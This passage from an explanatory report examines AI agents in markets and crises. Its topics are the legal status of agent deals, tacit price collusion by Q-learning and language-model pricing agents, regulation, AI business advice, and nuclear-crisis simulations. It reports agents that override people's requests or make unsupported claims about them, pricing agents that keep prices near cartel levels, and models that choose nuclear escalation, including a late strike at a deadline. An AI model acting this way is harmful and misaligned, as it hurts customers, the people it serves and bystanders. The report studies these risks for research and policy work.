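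Lawmakers have addressed whether an agent's deal is binding more fully than what the agent owes anyone. Anthropic wrote in *Project Deal* that legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf don't exist yet, but that is slightly overstated. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. A 2024 United Nations model law takes a similar approach, but it applies only in countries that enact it. The buyer of the $900 iPhone might therefore have to pay for it.

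These laws don't require the software to be loyal. A human agent, such as an estate agent, generally has a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Software can't owe that duty because it isn't a legal person, so someone would have to decide whether the company that supplies it does. That company may also supply the agent on the other side, as Anthropic did in every sale in Project Deal. A law firm usually needs informed consent from both the buyer and the seller to represent them both in a negotiation.

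People may also do better sharing one agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated four everyday situations in which people share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, groups did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some of the separate agents overrode other people's requests or made unsupported claims about them. But people ordering dinner together mostly want the same thing. An agent serving both sides of the bicycle sale would have the seller's minimum of 40 and the buyer's maximum of 70, and would have to decide for itself how to divide the 30 between them.

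## Do pricing algorithms learn to collude?

The agents in the last section haggled directly. Rival shops' pricing programs usually have no contact, but each can see the other's prices and respond to them. *Tacit collusion* means that rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Pricing programs often collude this way in simulations, though the result depends heavily on the program, its instructions and its rivals, and there is less evidence from real markets.

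### A market with four sellers

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a market that much of this research shares. Four firms each sell one product, which costs 1 to make, and all set their prices at the same moment in every round. If firm $i$ charges $p_i$, the share of shoppers who buy from it is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1}.$$

The 1 at the end stands for buying nothing. The products differ a little, so a firm that charges slightly more than its rivals loses some but not all of its customers.

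If the firms compete only once, the equilibrium price is 1.33, and each firm earns 0.08 per shopper in the market. A single owner of all four firms would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 per shopper from each firm. About 24% of shoppers would buy nothing at that price, compared with 2% at the equilibrium price.

Now let one firm cut its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05. Its term in the formula is $e^2 = 7.39$, and each rival's is 0.82. Its share of shoppers is $7.39/(7.39 + 3 \times 0.82 + 1) = 0.68$, and at a margin of 0.50 it earns 0.34 for that round. If the rivals respond by going back to the competitive price for good, the firm gains 0.14 once and then loses 0.12 in every later round. The formula $g/(1+g)$ from the first section, with $g = 0.14/0.12$, shows how much the next round must be worth relative to this one for the threat to deter the cut:

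$$\delta \ge \frac{0.14}{0.14 + 0.12} \approx 0.54.$$

A cut to 1.60 is slightly more tempting and raises the threshold to about 0.56. A firm that changes its prices daily values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so impatience will rarely prevent collusion here. The punishment doesn't need to be permanent. At $\delta = 0.95$, two rounds at the competitive price would cost the firm 0.22, more than it gained from the cut. But charging 1.33 in every round is also an equilibrium, so we can't tell from these calculations which of the two equilibria a pair of programs will reach.

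To measure where they end up, researchers use a *collusion index*:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}.$$

The index is 0% when firms earn competitive profits and 100% when they earn as much as a perfect cartel. It can be low even when prices are high. If all four firms charge 3.00, so few people buy that each firm earns only 0.03. The index is then about −40%, even though customers are worse off than under a cartel.

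### How simple learners came to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied this kind of market with a simple form of reinforcement learning called *Q-learning*. Each program keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,p)$ for every situation $s$, here the prices in the last round, and every price $p$ it could charge next. The entry estimates all the profit that will follow. After each round, the program adjusts it:

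$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program just made, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\alpha$ sets how far a single result moves the estimate. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry. It sometimes picks a price at random instead, but does so less often as training goes on.

This rule contains no instruction to collude, but the situation includes the rival's last price, so a program can respond differently to a low price than to a high one. If the rival tends to answer a price cut with another, cutting leads to a situation with low expected future profits. The last term in the formula includes those profits in the entry for cutting, so the program learns to avoid price cuts.

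The trained programs charged well above the competitive price. To find out why, Calvano and colleagues made one program cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The researchers got similar results with unequal costs, unequal demand and more firms.

This kind of training is slow. Researchers typically consider such a program trained only when its preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 rounds, which would take 274 years at one price change a day. A firm could train the program in a simulator instead, but the program might then do badly against real rivals.

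### Strategy or accident?

Some economists doubt that high prices in these simulations reflect a strategy. Lee recounts the main objections. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, and separately Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, showed that programs that explore too little can appear to collude. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza traced similar outcomes to the learning rule.

The two bread shops from the second section show how this can happen. Suppose their programs happen to change prices together, so that both charge $5 for a while and then both charge $4. Each program records a profit of about $150 at $5 and $100 at $4, so it settles on $5. Neither has often charged $4 while its rival charged $5, so neither has much data showing that undercutting would earn $160. The price stays high without either shop threatening the other. John Asker and colleagues found that prices can depend on whether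 a program also learns from what its other prices would have earned. A program that did so here would learn that undercutting earns $160 and would start to undercut.

If high prices come from poor exploration, they should fall as software improves, because a competitor with better software can profit by undercutting. Better software won't help customers if the prices are instead sustained by a credible threat to punish undercutting.

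The forced price cut is good evidence of a threat in the programs that Calvano and colleagues trained, but other learners behave differently. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning programs in every combination, in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without a method called UCB had reached competitive prices. UCB favours prices that might still turn out to be profitable, and two copies of it stayed close to the highest price allowed. UCB learns only from its own profit and doesn't use the rival's price, so these high prices fit the accident explanation better than the strategy one.

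### Language models as sellers

The main practical obstacle to using Q-learning is that it needs training on the particular market, which a language model does not. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote itself a short plan for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention collusion or that the rival was also a program.

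Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on how the prompt ended. One version ended with the instruction that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged bolder experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The first version led to clearly higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a cartel's. The second version gave the agents no new information, because agents given the first also said, when asked, that lower prices sell more.

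To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let the agent choose again. It then set a substantially higher price. An agent's own explanation could not establish that such a sentence can raise prices, but this experiment does. The fear may still not account for most of the effect, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war. The agents' prices also rose and fell with their rival's, which is consistent with rewarding high prices and punishing low ones.

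Fish and colleagues found that their GPT-4 results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker version of the same pattern. In a set of seven runs per prompt, the average price was 1.73 with the first prompt and 1.40 with the second, which differed by only a few lines. The competitive price for two sellers is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93, so on average the model overcharged only with the first prompt.

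Prices also depend on how a firm connects the model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents that saw a full record, including the rival's prices, and chose a price every round could keep prices high even where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Other agents received a summary of past results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, set the probability that software would draw each price. Two of these agents together moved towards competitive prices. An inspector who checked only the model and the prompt would miss this difference.

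### When sellers use different models

In the experiments above, both sellers usually ran the same program. Lee's four-firm market tests what happens when they don't. Every agent received the same short prompt, based on the one that produced the highest prices for Fish and colleagues, and a record of the last 20 rounds. Each combination of models played 200 rounds, 20 times over, and these are the averages for the last 50 rounds:

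| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 35% | 2.06 | 1 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
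| Two Claude, two GPT | −4% | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −11% | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT sellers captured none of the cartel's extra profit, but they weren't competing. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to around 3, where few customers buy. Their plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in four runs they all stayed there, describing this as a stable arrangement that nobody had a reason to leave.

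Mixing models didn't reliably protect customers. The average index was 31% in mixed markets and 40% in same-model markets, a gap that chance could easily explain. Which models were present mattered more. Gemini set the highest opening prices and stopped cutting at a higher price than the other models, so markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle high. Two GPT sellers kept almost any market from settling. These patterns are only suggestive, because most of the differences between particular mixtures and their same-model markets are too uncertain to be conclusive individually after correcting for the number of comparisons. The clearest difference was in the market with one of each model, where prices came close to competitive levels.

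Raising the price wasn't the most profitable strategy. With two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. Charging six cents less earned DeepSeek an index of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. Claude also earned slightly more than Gemini when the two shared a market, and only GPT earned less than Gemini. Economists have long expected this result under *price leadership*, in which one firm keeps its price high and the others charge slightly less and take its customers.

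Gemini put up with this because it had nearly stopped responding. After round 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. The threat in the calculation above was therefore largely missing. High prices lasted because the agents seldom tried a serious cut, not because a cut would have failed. (The count includes cuts of a single cent, so a drop to 1.50 might bring a stronger response.)

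Lee used each company's cheapest model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash) with reasoning at the lowest setting, so the ranking is weak evidence about the companies' best models. More reasoning might reveal that rivals don't respond to price cuts, or make it clearer why a price war would hurt. The GPT-5.2 result suggests that more reasoning doesn't by itself bring prices down.

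### Is this kind of collusion fragile?

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a more reassuring conclusion from the same kind of market in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They used a small open reasoning model and mostly two sellers. They varied the agents' goals and the information available to them, rather than which company's model they used. For example, they instructed impatient agents to consider only the current round's profit.

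They report how far prices rose above 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The last column below shows the collusion index calculated from their average prices, assuming all sellers charged the average.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 91% |
| A larger and a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 87% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 49% |
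| One agent can't see the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% | 57% |

Differences in patience and data clearly weakened collusion, but calling it "fragile" is too strong, because the mixed pairs still captured between a third and a half of what a cartel would gain. An agent that ignores future profits is also an extreme case that few firms would choose.

The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the effect of adding sellers is smaller than it looks. With four sellers the competitive price is 1.33, as in Lee's market, so a price of 1.63 is 23% above it, not 11%. With five, prices never settled, but the lowest price on offer still averaged 1.51, against a competitive price of about 1.31. Three sellers charged 2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three but also a round number that agents might pick anyway.

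The result also depends on the model. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their main tests with GPT-5 mini, two patient agents charged 2.31. The pair with unequal patience charged 2.00 and the pair with unequal data charged 2.09, which is less but still above the monopoly price of 1.92.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since both find that running different language models doesn't reliably prevent high prices. In Keppo and colleagues' paper, a larger model paired with a smaller one took longer to settle than two identical models, but ended up at almost the same price. Collusion weakened when sellers had different aims or information, which Lee held constant. It weakened most when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program, because the Q-learning program kept changing its price and the language model eventually followed it down. Customers may therefore have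 less protection from high prices when shops each use a different company's pricing assistant than when the shops run their businesses differently.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell the agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues did this with GPT-5 mini, the patient pair's price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Customers benefit, but the firm makes almost no profit, so it has a strong reason to delete the instruction. An instruction may also fail. *Institutional AI* (2026) studies firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. According to Lee's account, a ban in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

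Garra compared three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the prompt that led to high prices:

- A warning that the market was under surveillance lowered the average price from 1.73 to 1.58, and six of seven runs still ended above the competitive price.
- A penalty that grew with the size and length of the overcharging lowered it to 1.51. The agents saw only their reduced profits and had no information about the penalty.
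- A third seller that charged random prices around 1.47 brought it down to 1.33, below the competitive price for that market.

The penalty looks the most promising because it changes the firm's incentives and doesn't depend on its goodwill. But the simulation gave its regulator the exact competitive price, which a real regulator would have to estimate from uncertain costs and demand. The effect of adding a third seller is hard to interpret, since another competitor lowers prices even without collusion. These are early results, from a single model with seven runs per condition.

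A marketplace operator can also try to discourage collusion by showing shoppers the cheaper sellers first, so that a price cut brings in more customers. Justin Johnson and colleagues have studied such rules. In the earlier calculation, they increase the one-round gain from undercutting, so collusion requires more patience.

### Petrol stations and AI traders

The best-known field study is of German petrol stations, where pricing software spread from about 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins rose where two competing stations had both adopted the software, but not where only one had or where the adopting station had no local competitor. Better estimates of what drivers would pay are therefore unlikely to explain the rise, because they would also have raised margins at stations without competitors.

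Still, the researchers had no record of which stations used the software, so they had to infer it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. The finding matches the theory well, but the study cannot show how the programs produced this result. Separate programs may have learned to avoid competing, or competitors may have bought the same product.

Software can also raise prices without collusion. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) showed that prices rise for all sellers when one can reprice faster than the rest. A slow seller gains little by cutting its price if a fast rival will undercut it within the hour, so it keeps its price up, and the fast seller can then charge more too. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing, though those firms may also differ from others in many other ways.

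Financial traders can also gain by colluding. A speculator who knows that a share is underpriced wants to buy a lot of it, but heavy buying pushes up the price and uses up the profit. A group of speculators would earn more if they all held back. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2024) found that simulated traders using Q-learning learned to do this without communicating. In some conditions they relied on the threat of aggressive trading, and in others they held back because they had all made the same learning error. These two mechanisms parallel the two sides of the dispute about pricing programs. This behavior also harms people who never trade with them, because share prices then reflect less of what informed traders know. Gary Gensler cited this research as a reason for concern when he was head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but it comes from a simulation, not from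 trading records.

### What the law forbids

American and European law both treat price-fixing agreements very differently from high prices that firms arrive at separately. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 US law against price-fixing, requires some form of agreement. Competitors who send confidential data to a shared pricing program may have made such an agreement.

In July 2026, the Third Circuit allowed such a case to go ahead in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment* (2026). Hotel guests had sued several Atlantic City casino-hotels and Cendyn, which supplies their pricing software. They allege that each hotel continuously sent its private room prices and occupancy figures to the software, which combined the hotels' data and recommended a price to each. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of the recommendations, and staff needed special permission to override one. According to the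 complaint, the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. That would be odd in a competitive market, since casinos also lose gambling revenue when rooms are empty.

Lawyers call this arrangement a *hub-and-spoke* conspiracy. The software company is the hub, the hotels are the spokes, and the guests must show that the hotels had an agreement with each other, which is the rim. The court repeated that similar pricing isn't enough to show an agreement. It found one plausible mainly because of the allegation that each hotel knew its competitors were also supplying private data and following the recommendations. The judges borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, which says that if a man named Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm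 probably may not either.

The court ruled only that the complaint describes a possible violation. The guests still have to prove it, and the judges said they were drawing no conclusions about how the software works. It was the first time a federal appeals court had let a claim of this kind proceed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). In 2025 the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar case against Las Vegas casino-hotels and the same software company. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), claims so far tend to survive if competitors allegedly pooled confidential data, and to fail otherwise.

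Some states have gone further. A California law in force since January 2026 covers pricing software that two or more businesses use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans businesses from using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from pressuring another business to follow its recommendations. It also makes these cases easier to bring. If two shops give the same language model each other's public prices, the model might fit California's definition of shared software, but a violation would still require an agreement or pressure. New York has restricted rent-setting software that coordinates landlords' prices.

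In Europe, the ban on agreements between competitors also covers looser coordination, known as *concerted practices*. Morgan Lewis's *Algorithmic pricing emerges as enforcement priority for EU and UK antitrust regulators* (2025) explains that either can happen through shared software. A senior European Commission official confirmed in July 2025 that several investigations of algorithmic pricing were under way.

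The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted in September, deal with dominant firms that shut out competitors, for example by selling below cost, which is a different problem from collusion. Crowell & Moring's *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026) notes that a firm with less than 40% of a market is generally unlikely to count as dominant. Each of Lee's four sellers would have about 25%. Sellers who quietly keep prices high also don't shut competitors out, since high prices tend to attract new ones.

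Independent programs that never communicate therefore mostly fall outside these rules, even if customers pay as much as a cartel would charge. The Third Circuit accepted that firms in a market with few sellers can keep prices high just by watching one another. But firms may still face legal risk: Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

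The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit certain pricing programs outright, including those that reward competitors for high prices and punish them for low ones. Investigators can't rerun a manager's decisions, but they can feed a program a simulated price cut and see how it responds, as Calvano and colleagues did. To test a language model this way, they would need the exact prompt, record format and version that the firm used. Even then, a test for punishment would miss much of what happened in Lee's markets, where Claude and Gemini kept prices high without responding to most price cuts.

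## Can leaders rely on AI advice in business and in international crises?

Leaders can use AI advice as one input if they are able to judge it, but the evidence does not justify following it on trust. In a trial with small businesses, AI advice left the weaker ones worse off and may have helped the stronger ones. In simulated nuclear crises, a model's choices could change with the deadline or the country it was advising, or from one run to the next. A pricing program gets sales data within days of setting a price, but a chief executive who enters a new market, or a president who answers an ultimatum, may wait years for the result and never learn what the alternative would have brought.

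### What changes when the AI only advises

In an international crisis, members of the same cabinet may disagree about how much a lost province matters compared with a thousand deaths, and no calculation can settle that, whereas poker players agree on what a chip is worth. There is also much less experience to learn from. A poker program can practise on millions of hands, but no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought a nuclear war.

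The outcome also depends on the person using the AI, who may ignore a good suggestion, follow a bad one or ask the wrong question. The wording of an answer can matter as much as its content. In an example from Wu and colleagues, people think more about the risk of a business strategy when they hear that it has a 10% chance of failure than when they hear that it has a 90% chance of success.

### A correct solution to the wrong game

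Suppose country A must decide whether to mobilise its army over a disputed border. If it doesn't, nothing changes and both sides get 0. If it does, country B can back down, which gives A 4 and B −2, or fight, which gives A −10 and B −5. B loses less by backing down, so by backward induction, A should mobilise and expect a gain of 4.

Now suppose B's leader would lose office after backing down, so that this outcome is worth −6 to B instead of −2. B would rather fight, and A should stay at home. The reasoning is correct both times, but a single number about somebody else's fears has reversed the advice. If A's analysts put the probability of the second case at $p$, mobilising earns an average of

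$$4(1-p) - 10p = 4 - 14p,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is below about 29%. Estimating $p$ takes somebody who knows B's politics. As Wu and colleagues point out, formal logic makes a conclusion certain without checking whether the premises are true.

The modeller can also leave out a payoff. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine language models advise a country called Alpha in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win, a launch would win at once, and nobody could retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians. In one version, Alpha was so far ahead that it would win without launching.

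GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still chose to launch in all 30 English runs of that version. Claude Opus 4.6 never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in 40% of runs. Launching was the best choice under the rules, which guaranteed victory with no penalty. When they held back, the Claude models seem to have considered a downside that the prompt omitted. Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English runs where its reasoning used moral terms, and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't.

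That restraint was fragile and depended on language. With the same prompt in Japanese, Sonnet never launched in this version, and its launch rate fell from 93% to 17% in a version where the two sides were level. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and told Sonnet which language to reason in, it launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. A government that cares about deaths should therefore mention them in its question rather than rely on the model to bring them up.

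### A trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested AI business advice on 640 owners of small firms in Kenya, including fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet shops. A random half could ask an adviser built on GPT-4 unlimited questions through WhatsApp. It answered each with three to five suggestions and explained how to carry them out. The other half received a standard business guide, so both groups had something that might prompt them to think about their firms. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, 80% of participants had never used generative AI.

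The researchers surveyed owners about sales and profits four times over the next two months. On average, the adviser made no clear difference, with an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). The researchers had also planned in advance to compare owners whose firms were above and below the median before the trial. Those below it did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those above it did about 15% better. Chance could still explain the gain in the higher group, but the evidence that the two groups differed is stronger.

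*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* finds that both groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but chose different suggestions to act on. The paper's 2024 draft had suggested a different explanation, that struggling owners asked about harder problems.

If that is right, a better model would solve only part of the problem. GPT-4 is now very old, and current models would probably give fewer bad suggestions, but an owner who can't tell which of five reasonable ideas suits the shop may still pick the wrong one. Two months of self-reported profits also can't show whether a change paid off in the long run.

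### Judging business plans

Several studies have tested whether language models and experts agree about which plans are good. Felipe Csaszar and colleagues (2024) used plans from a start-up accelerator and a competition, and found that language models could write and assess strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. Anil Doshi and colleagues (2025) compared how language models and experts ranked two sets of 60 business models. Single AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings combined across many language models, prompts and assigned roles tended to resemble the experts'.

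This is a practical reason to ask a model many times and average its answers. It doesn't show that the advice is right, because investors often back firms that fail, and a model that agrees with them may share their mistakes. A plan's success also depends on how competitors respond to it.

In a 2025 experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that individuals with AI developed product ideas about as good as those of two-person teams without it. Experts judged only written proposals, so the result is weak evidence of how well the products would sell.

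### Go players, who get quick feedback

Go shows what people can learn from a superhuman program under much better conditions. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021, using a Go program to estimate the quality of each move. The players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and the quality of these new moves improved.

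Sukwoong Choi and colleagues looked at 749,190 moves by professional players from the years around the public release of one such program. Play improved most early in the game, when players are most uncertain, and younger players improved more than older ones.

Both studies use a program to score the moves, so copying a program's style counts as improvement even where the style is no better. This matters little in most positions because the programs are so far ahead of human players, though the ring attacks on KataGo show that their judgement can fail. A bigger problem is that the result may not carry over to other decisions, because Go players learn under conditions that entrepreneurs mostly lack and a president in a nuclear crisis lacks entirely. A Go player can try a move at home, see at once how it changes the estimated chance of winning, and go back to try another. Everyone agrees on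 what winning means, and the player later has to choose moves alone in a real match, which tests whether they learned the lesson.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The most widely reported study of AI in crises is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), by Kenneth Payne, who also co-authored the work on evolutionary tournaments described earlier. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

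In every turn, each side went through three steps without seeing what the other was doing:

1. **Reflection.** The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. **Forecast.** It predicted the opponent's next action and stated how confident it was.
3. **Decision.** It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be different.

The models chose actions from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne showed them descriptions of the options but not their numerical scores. The software then revealed both actions and moved territory towards the side that had escalated further. A large enough lead ended the game. Actions at the nuclear level also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally escalating by one to three steps.

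At least one side crossed the threshold for battlefield nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76% of games, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's cities. Opponents backed off after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

All-out nuclear attacks happened three times. Gemini chose one deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a "final nuclear warning" and a campaign of battlefield strikes, which the accident rule raised to all-out attacks. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong forum essay, criticizes the study's totals for mixing accidents with choices. The criticism is fair, although Payne's text does separate them.

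### What a deadline did

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario gave a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Leaving out the games between copies, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

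Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its behavior the most when games had a deadline. It crossed the battlefield nuclear threshold 17% of the time without a deadline, when opponents came to exploit its restraint, and in every game with one. In one game with a deadline, it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns while losing ground, then ordered multiple nuclear strikes on turn 19 of 20. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through.

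The reasoning resembles that of players in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, when nobody can retaliate later against a defection. An official who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended exercises would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

The deadline may not fully explain the escalation, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different storylines. In one, players read that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". Another described the overthrow of the government and added that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate time pressure from the rest of the scenario. But GPT-5.2 also escalated in the two deadline scenarios with milder wording, so the alarming text can't be the whole explanation.

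### Is nuclear use really "near-universal"?

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that Payne called nuclear use "near-universal" in a blog post. Nuclear weapons were used in nearly every game, but in only a small share of the models' roughly 650 choices. Payne counts 28 choices at or above the battlefield threshold that were followed by a turn in which the opponent could respond. Even if both players had also crossed that threshold in the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or 11% of choices.

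A small risk in each choice adds up over a long crisis. The average game had about 31 choices. If each independently had a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, 96% of games would have at least one crossing. The count also includes threats against cities, which rank above battlefield strikes on the ladder even though nothing is fired.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, asked eight models for single decisions in 151 expert-written scenarios. It varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Threatening to use them was much more common, at up to 22% of answers for the Chinese model GLM-4.7.

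The answers were unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once would get a confident recommendation with no sign that another run might contradict it. Consistency did not imply caution, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers and also recommended nuclear use most often.

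The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording of the prompt did. Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the difference between countries may be sensible, since Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

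### Earlier comparisons with human experts

Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so neither can show whether the models are more warlike than officials would be. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, makes that comparison for older models. In it, 214 national-security experts in 48 teams played a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game, which offered 21 possible actions.

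The models chose many of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did: 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The other differences were mixed. The models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon pick targets. The study found that models can be more aggressive than people, but later papers often cite it as proof that they are.

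Other results were more worrying for leaders who want AI advice. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. Simulated team members hardly disagreed with one another, and describing them all as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

In another 2024 study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries. Most models escalated, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. All these models are obsolete, but the 2026 studies also found escalation in much newer models, whose behavior varied with the scenario.

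### Does the model escalate, or does the game make it?

Payne's scoring rule gives territory to whoever escalates further, and one side can fire nuclear weapons without automatically losing, so conceding has no obvious benefit in the game. The payoff may be misspecified here, as in the border example. A model that plays to win under these rules should escalate, regardless of what it would recommend to a real president.

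League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found some support for this. Their AI players led two nuclear powers in a border crisis, set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war, even after one side received new battlefield nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version only a few times, and they say they can't tell whether the lack of assigned goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's.

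The answer options offered do seem to affect what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" as an extra option. On arms control, where the only other options were to cooperate or not, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time.

Payne responds to the charge of priming by arguing that all three models received the same material and behaved very differently, whichever side they played. This shows that the models have tendencies of their own, but the scenario could still have made all three escalate more while leaving the differences between them intact.

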